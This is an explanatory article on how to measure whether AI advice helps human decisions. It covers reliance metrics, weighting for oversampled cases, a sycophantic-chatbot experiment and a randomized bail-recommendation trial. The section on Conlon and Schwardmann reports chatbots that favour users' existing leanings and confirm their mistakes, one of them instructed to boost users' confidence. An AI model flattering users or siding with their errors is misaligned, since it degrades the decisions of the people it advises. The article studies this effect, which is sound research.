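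The net value of advice also depends on how much time it takes. Suppose an error costs $100 and a minute of the person's time costs $2. A's 4.7-point gain over a second look is then worth $4.70 per decision. If reading a one-line suggestion takes ten seconds longer than reconsidering alone, the extra time costs about $0.33 and the net value is about $4.37. If the advice comes as a conversation that takes three minutes longer, the extra time costs $6 and the net value is −$1.30.

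An AI that saves time can pay for itself even if decisions get a little worse. At $100 an error, B's extra errors cost $3.70 per decision, so it would break even if it saved just under two minutes per decision. At $1,000 an error, it would have to save more than 18 minutes.

### Undoing the oversampling of AI errors

Many researchers deliberately include extra cases where the AI is wrong, and this distorts the net value more than it distorts RAIR or RSR. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases, and Advisor A is right on 7,500 and wrong on 2,500. The researchers draw 500 from each group. After seeing A's advice, people are right in 84% of the cases where the advice is right and 42% of the cases where it is wrong. Their accuracy in the study is 63%, only 3 points above that of their first judgments.

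To recover the figure for ordinary work, each decision is weighted by one divided by its probability of selection. The 500 cases where A is right were drawn from 7,500, so each counts 15 times. The 500 cases where it is wrong were drawn from 2,500, so each counts 5 times. Weighted accuracy is (420 × 15 + 210 × 5) / (500 × 15 + 500 × 5), or 73.5%, and the gain is 13.5 points.

The control group's decisions need the same weights. Cases the AI gets wrong are often harder for people, as they were for the clinicians in the melanoma study, so oversampling those cases also lowers the control group's accuracy.

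If the AI sees the participant's initial judgment before giving advice, researchers can't know which cases it will get wrong until the participant has answered. They can instead oversample the cases it gets wrong without seeing that judgment, and the weights will still be correct because they depend only on how the cases were chosen. But weighting can't correct for participants losing trust in the AI because it fails more often in the study than in ordinary work.

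### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Net value measures how much the advice helped, but not how much it could have helped. Guo and colleagues measure the difference between these amounts using an imaginary ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first judgment and the AI's advice, then picks either the judgment or the advice, whichever has the higher expected payoff. Their framework uses four levels of performance and two losses.

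| Quantity | Definition | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Better of always taking the first judgment and always taking the AI's advice | 75% | 67% |
| Rational benchmark | Best choice between the two answers in every case | 90% | 70% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Best choices by someone who sides with the AI in the same share of disagreements as real people do | 82.5% | 66.9% |
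| Actual performance | What people achieved | 73.5% | 65.1% |
| Reliance loss | (Rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline) | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Discrimination loss | (Mis-reliant benchmark − actual performance) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The benchmarks are the accuracies that users of A and B would reach if they always chose correctly between their initial answer and the AI's. These can be below 100%, because when the AI agrees with a wrong initial answer, the user has no correct answer to choose.

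Reliance loss is the accuracy lost by siding with the AI too often or too rarely. People switch to A's answer in 225 of the 450 disagreements, although A is right in 300 of the 450. Someone who also switched 225 times, but always in the right cases, would be right in 82.5% of all decisions, so 7.5 percentage points of the shortfall come from the number of switches. Discrimination loss is the accuracy lost by switching in the wrong cases. Of the 225 switches, 45 are to wrong advice. Each of these means two fewer right decisions, because it replaces a right answer with a wrong one and uses up a switch that could have corrected a wrong answer. This accounts for the other 9 points.

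Telling people how accurate the AI is may help when reliance loss is large, but when discrimination loss is large, they need help recognising which pieces of advice are good. Guo and colleagues caution that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

The benchmark is 90% with A but only 70% with B, because B confirms 200 errors that A corrects. Neither loss captures this difference, since both measure how far users fall short of the benchmark their own AI's advice allows. B's users fall only 4.9 percentage points short of their benchmark, while A's users fall 16.5 short. After dividing by the room for improvement (3 points with B and 15 with A), B's users seem to have the larger reliance loss. Researchers comparing AIs should therefore report the benchmark. With a benchmark of 70%, even a flawless user of B would beat people who correct 25% of their errors without AI by only 1.2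 points.

The 90% benchmark is also optimistic because it assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows which answer is right in every disagreement. If all 450 disagreements looked alike, the best policy would be to follow A every time. The benchmark would then equal the 75% baseline, and combining the two sets of answers would not improve on it.

Real cases fall in between, so Guo and colleagues calculate two bounds. The upper bound treats every case as unique and its outcome as known, as if with perfect hindsight. For the lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group and test it on held-out data. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

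### Three experiments in a new light

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In a hotel review experiment by Lai and Tan, always following the AI beat almost all of the participants' results. An ideal decision-maker would have done only slightly better than the AI, so participants could have added little, however well they judged the advice. Researchers can easily check this before running a study, and doing so would have shown that the task was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

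In the second experiment, people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues, who ran it, suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

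The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Judging first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people see which advice to trust.

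The framework allows a choice between only two answers, so it doesn't fit numerical estimates, where people often settle between their own estimate and the AI's. It also doesn't show how much discrimination loss comes from people misjudging when the AI is likely to be right and how much comes from misjudging when they are likely to be right themselves.

### How often people follow the AI and how accurate they are

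When people see advice from the start, researchers know only how often the final decisions match it. Schoeffer and colleagues call this share adherence and show that it limits the range of possible accuracy but doesn't determine it. A's advice was correct 75% of the time, and people overrode 22.5% of it. Their accuracy would have been 52.5% if every override had been a mistake and 97.5% if every override had fixed an error. Their actual accuracy was 73.5%.

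Two groups can therefore reach the same accuracy while relying on the AI very differently. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, people who follow only 30% of its advice, all of it correct, are right in 60% of decisions. So are people who follow 90% of its advice and override only correct advice. An intervention that moved people from the first pattern to the second would leave accuracy unchanged, even though they would have gone from following only correct advice to overriding only correct advice.

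Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of reliance by where people's accuracy falls in the possible range, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A's users score (73.5 − 52.5) / (97.5 − 52.5), or 0.47. The formula contains the AI's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues state that AI accuracy does not influence the score and that researchers can therefore compare it across studies. If people follow the AI more often than it is right and choose at random when to override it, they score one minus the AI's accuracy, which is 0.25 with A.

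This affects one of their comparisons. They score one earlier experiment at 0.29 and another at 0.53, and conclude that people in the first relied on the AI much less well. Random overriding would have scored about 0.33 in the first and 0.43 in the second, so about 0.10 of the 0.24 gap comes from the difference between the AIs. The comparison still favours the second experiment, where people did somewhat better than random overriding, while those in the first did slightly worse.

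B's users can tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they accept 60% of corrections and only about 30% of wrong contradictions, just like A's users. Yet they score 0.34, almost exactly the 0.33 that random overriding would give, because B already agreed with them in 870 of the 1,000 cases. Without first judgments, all of that agreement counts as following the AI.

Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate how often people beat the AI by luck. If an AI is right on seven of ten questions and someone follows it on seven of the ten at random, they have an 18.3% chance of outscoring it. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 questions and the person follows it on 95 at random, the chance is 31.4%. Researchers who use AI alone as the baseline shouldn't read much into a single participant who beats it.

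The paper suggests using the F-score, a measure from machine learning, to weight errors unequally. It can treat following wrong advice as worse than overriding right advice, or the reverse. This distinction seldom matters, because a missed tumour does the same harm whether the doctor followed the AI or overruled it. It is better to weight each wrong decision by the harm it does. The common version of the F-score also gives no credit for overriding wrong advice, so a person who always follows an AI that is 70% accurate scores 82%.

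### A sycophantic chatbot that reduced errors

The economic decision experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann is the broadest test so far of whether advice from a sycophantic AI is better than none. After a participant stated a leaning on a task, a computer randomly assigned that task to one of three conditions. In one, the participant went straight to the final decision. In the other two, they first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One chatbot had instructions meant to imitate ordinary consumer products, and the other also had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning. Both ran on either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

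Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the person's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning, compared with 77% for the other chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned towards a higher figure and those of people who had leaned towards a lower one. Without a chat, the gap was about one standard deviation. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both groups moving towards each other. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the effect was significant in only ten, even at a lenient threshold. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected an AI of this kind to push people further apart.

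Seven of the tasks, such as working out a tax bill or updating a probability after new evidence, had a correct answer. On these, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who hadn't (p < 0.05). The benefit was modest, but it occurred even though the chatbot measurably took the user's side.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, choices ended up about as far apart as without a chat. Errors fell by less than with the ordinary chatbot, although that difference wasn't always significant. But people were more certain of their answers than after the ordinary chat. This resembles Advisor B, which leaves people less accurate than Advisor A does and may leave them just as confident.

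Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the benefit to what people learned from the chat. They argue that extra thinking time can't explain it, because both chatbots took three minutes and only one brought choices closer together. This is good evidence that the content of the conversation mattered, but thinking time could also have contributed. Three minutes of thought might have moderated people's choices while the sycophantic chatbot's arguments pushed them back. A condition with three minutes and no chatbot would have shown how much of the 0.12 came from the AI.

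### What the experiment shows about people who start out wrong

Advice can improve judgments on average while confirming many errors. Advisor B raises accuracy by 5.1 points over first judgments even though it confirms 300 of the 400 wrong ones. Similarly, the ordinary chatbot could have reduced average error while leaving many people more attached to a mistake.

People's leanings are too coarse a measure to show whether they decided better with the advice than they would have without it, and most of the tasks have no right answer. The movement towards the middle doesn't show this either, because someone who leaned the right way and then moved back would also have helped narrow the gap.

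Researchers could get closer with the seven tasks that have correct answers. They could mark a leaning as wrong when it points away from the correct answer, and compare the final errors of people whose leaning was wrong across the three conditions. The comparison would be fair because random assignment came after the leaning. The difficulty would be deciding where "low" ends and "high" begins in each task.

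The closest evidence comes from people who made a mistake on the two comprehension questions before a task. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.36 standard deviations among them and 0.19 among everyone else. This difference is consistent with the chatbot helping most where people had misunderstood something, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

The experiment also had no chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it can't show what people lose because consumer chatbots favour their views. Across tasks and chatbots, each additional percentage point of supportive arguments was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less narrowing of the gap. If that relationship held down to an even split of arguments, a neutral chatbot would have narrowed the gap by about another 0.13 standard deviations. This estimate doesn't show whether its users would also have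 made fewer errors.

An experiment under way at MIT may help. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes how the researchers distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which the AI moves its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, in which it flatters or reassures. They adjust both in the AI's answers and study how this affects the quality of people's decisions. Numerical sycophancy produces Advisor B's extra false confirmations, while flattery could accompany a good correction and might even make it easier to accept.

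### When researchers can see only some outcomes

In ordinary work, a decision can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. A judge who releases someone before trial will find out whether that person is arrested again. If the judge instead demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, the observed cases alone are not enough to calculate the judge's accuracy, with or without an AI.

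Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that researchers can still estimate the difference advice makes if they choose at random, case by case, whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. An invented example with 1,000 cases in each group shows how this works.

| Outcome | Judge alone | Judge with advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
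| Released, then arrested again | 150 | 120 | −30 |
| Released, not arrested again | 600 | 580 | −20 |
| Cash bail, behaviour if released unknown | 250 | 300 | +50 |

Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released 20 fewer of them after seeing the advice, so 20 more had to post bail unnecessarily. The judge also released 30 fewer people who went on to be arrested again. The advice therefore prevented 30 errors of one kind and caused 20 of the other, a net reduction of 10 errors per 1,000 cases. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many of the 250 or 300 bail decisions were mistakes.

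The calculation works with unequal costs too. Let c be the cost of an unnecessary bail decision relative to releasing someone who is arrested again. Each case gets a score:

- 1 if the judge released the person and they were arrested again
- −c if the judge released the person and they were not arrested again
- 0 if the judge demanded cash bail

The average score with advice minus the average score without it is the change in expected loss. In the example, this is (−30 + 20c) / 1,000, where c is the loss from an unnecessary bail decision divided by the loss from a release that ends in an arrest. Advice is therefore worth having only if c is less than 1.5. One equation in the journal article's derivation has a reversed sign, but the theorem that follows it is correct.

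Besides random assignment, the method assumes that the advice affects a person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that advice in one case does not affect decisions in later ones. The first assumption would fail if the judge told people their risk scores. The second would fail if the judge learned from the scores and applied the lesson to cases without them. The two groups would then look more alike than they should, and the advice would seem less influential than it was.

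The definition of an error is also narrow. It depends only on whether the person would be arrested if released, not on whether bail would have prevented the arrest.

### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to calculate scores. Combined with local rules, it recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit.

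Advice changed the judge's decisions without measurably improving them. According to the counts in an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen them and 75.5% when the judge had. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the advice and 25.6% with it, so the advice seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how many people did. Neither the overall error rate nor the rate of either kind of error changed significantly.

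The judge's agreement rate was 69.9% without the scores and 75.5% with them, an increase of 5.6 points. A court that looked only at the second figure might conclude that the judge relied heavily on the scores, which is another reason to record what people do without advice.

This trial's baseline is the judge's usual practice, which suits the question of whether to introduce the scores. Because the judge gave no judgment before seeing the scores, researchers can't say how many mistakes the scores corrected, confirmed or introduced. A null result could mean the judge mostly ignored the advice when it mattered, or that good and bad changes cancelled out.

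Comparing the judge with the scoring system alone is harder, because the system never made the decision by itself. When the system would have released someone but the judge demanded bail, we can't observe what would have happened without bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues so calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the difference between the judge and the system. The range is narrower when the two agree more often.

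Even with this uncertainty, the system clearly recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge imposed it. The judge was preferable whenever an unnecessary bail decision was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ended in a new arrest. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the system was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same information, also recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge imposed it.

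The researchers also looked for types of cases in which showing the recommendation would help, and found them only among people who had high scores for missing court and committing new crimes, as well as a warning for violence. Showing the recommendation only in those cases would have lowered the estimated error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.
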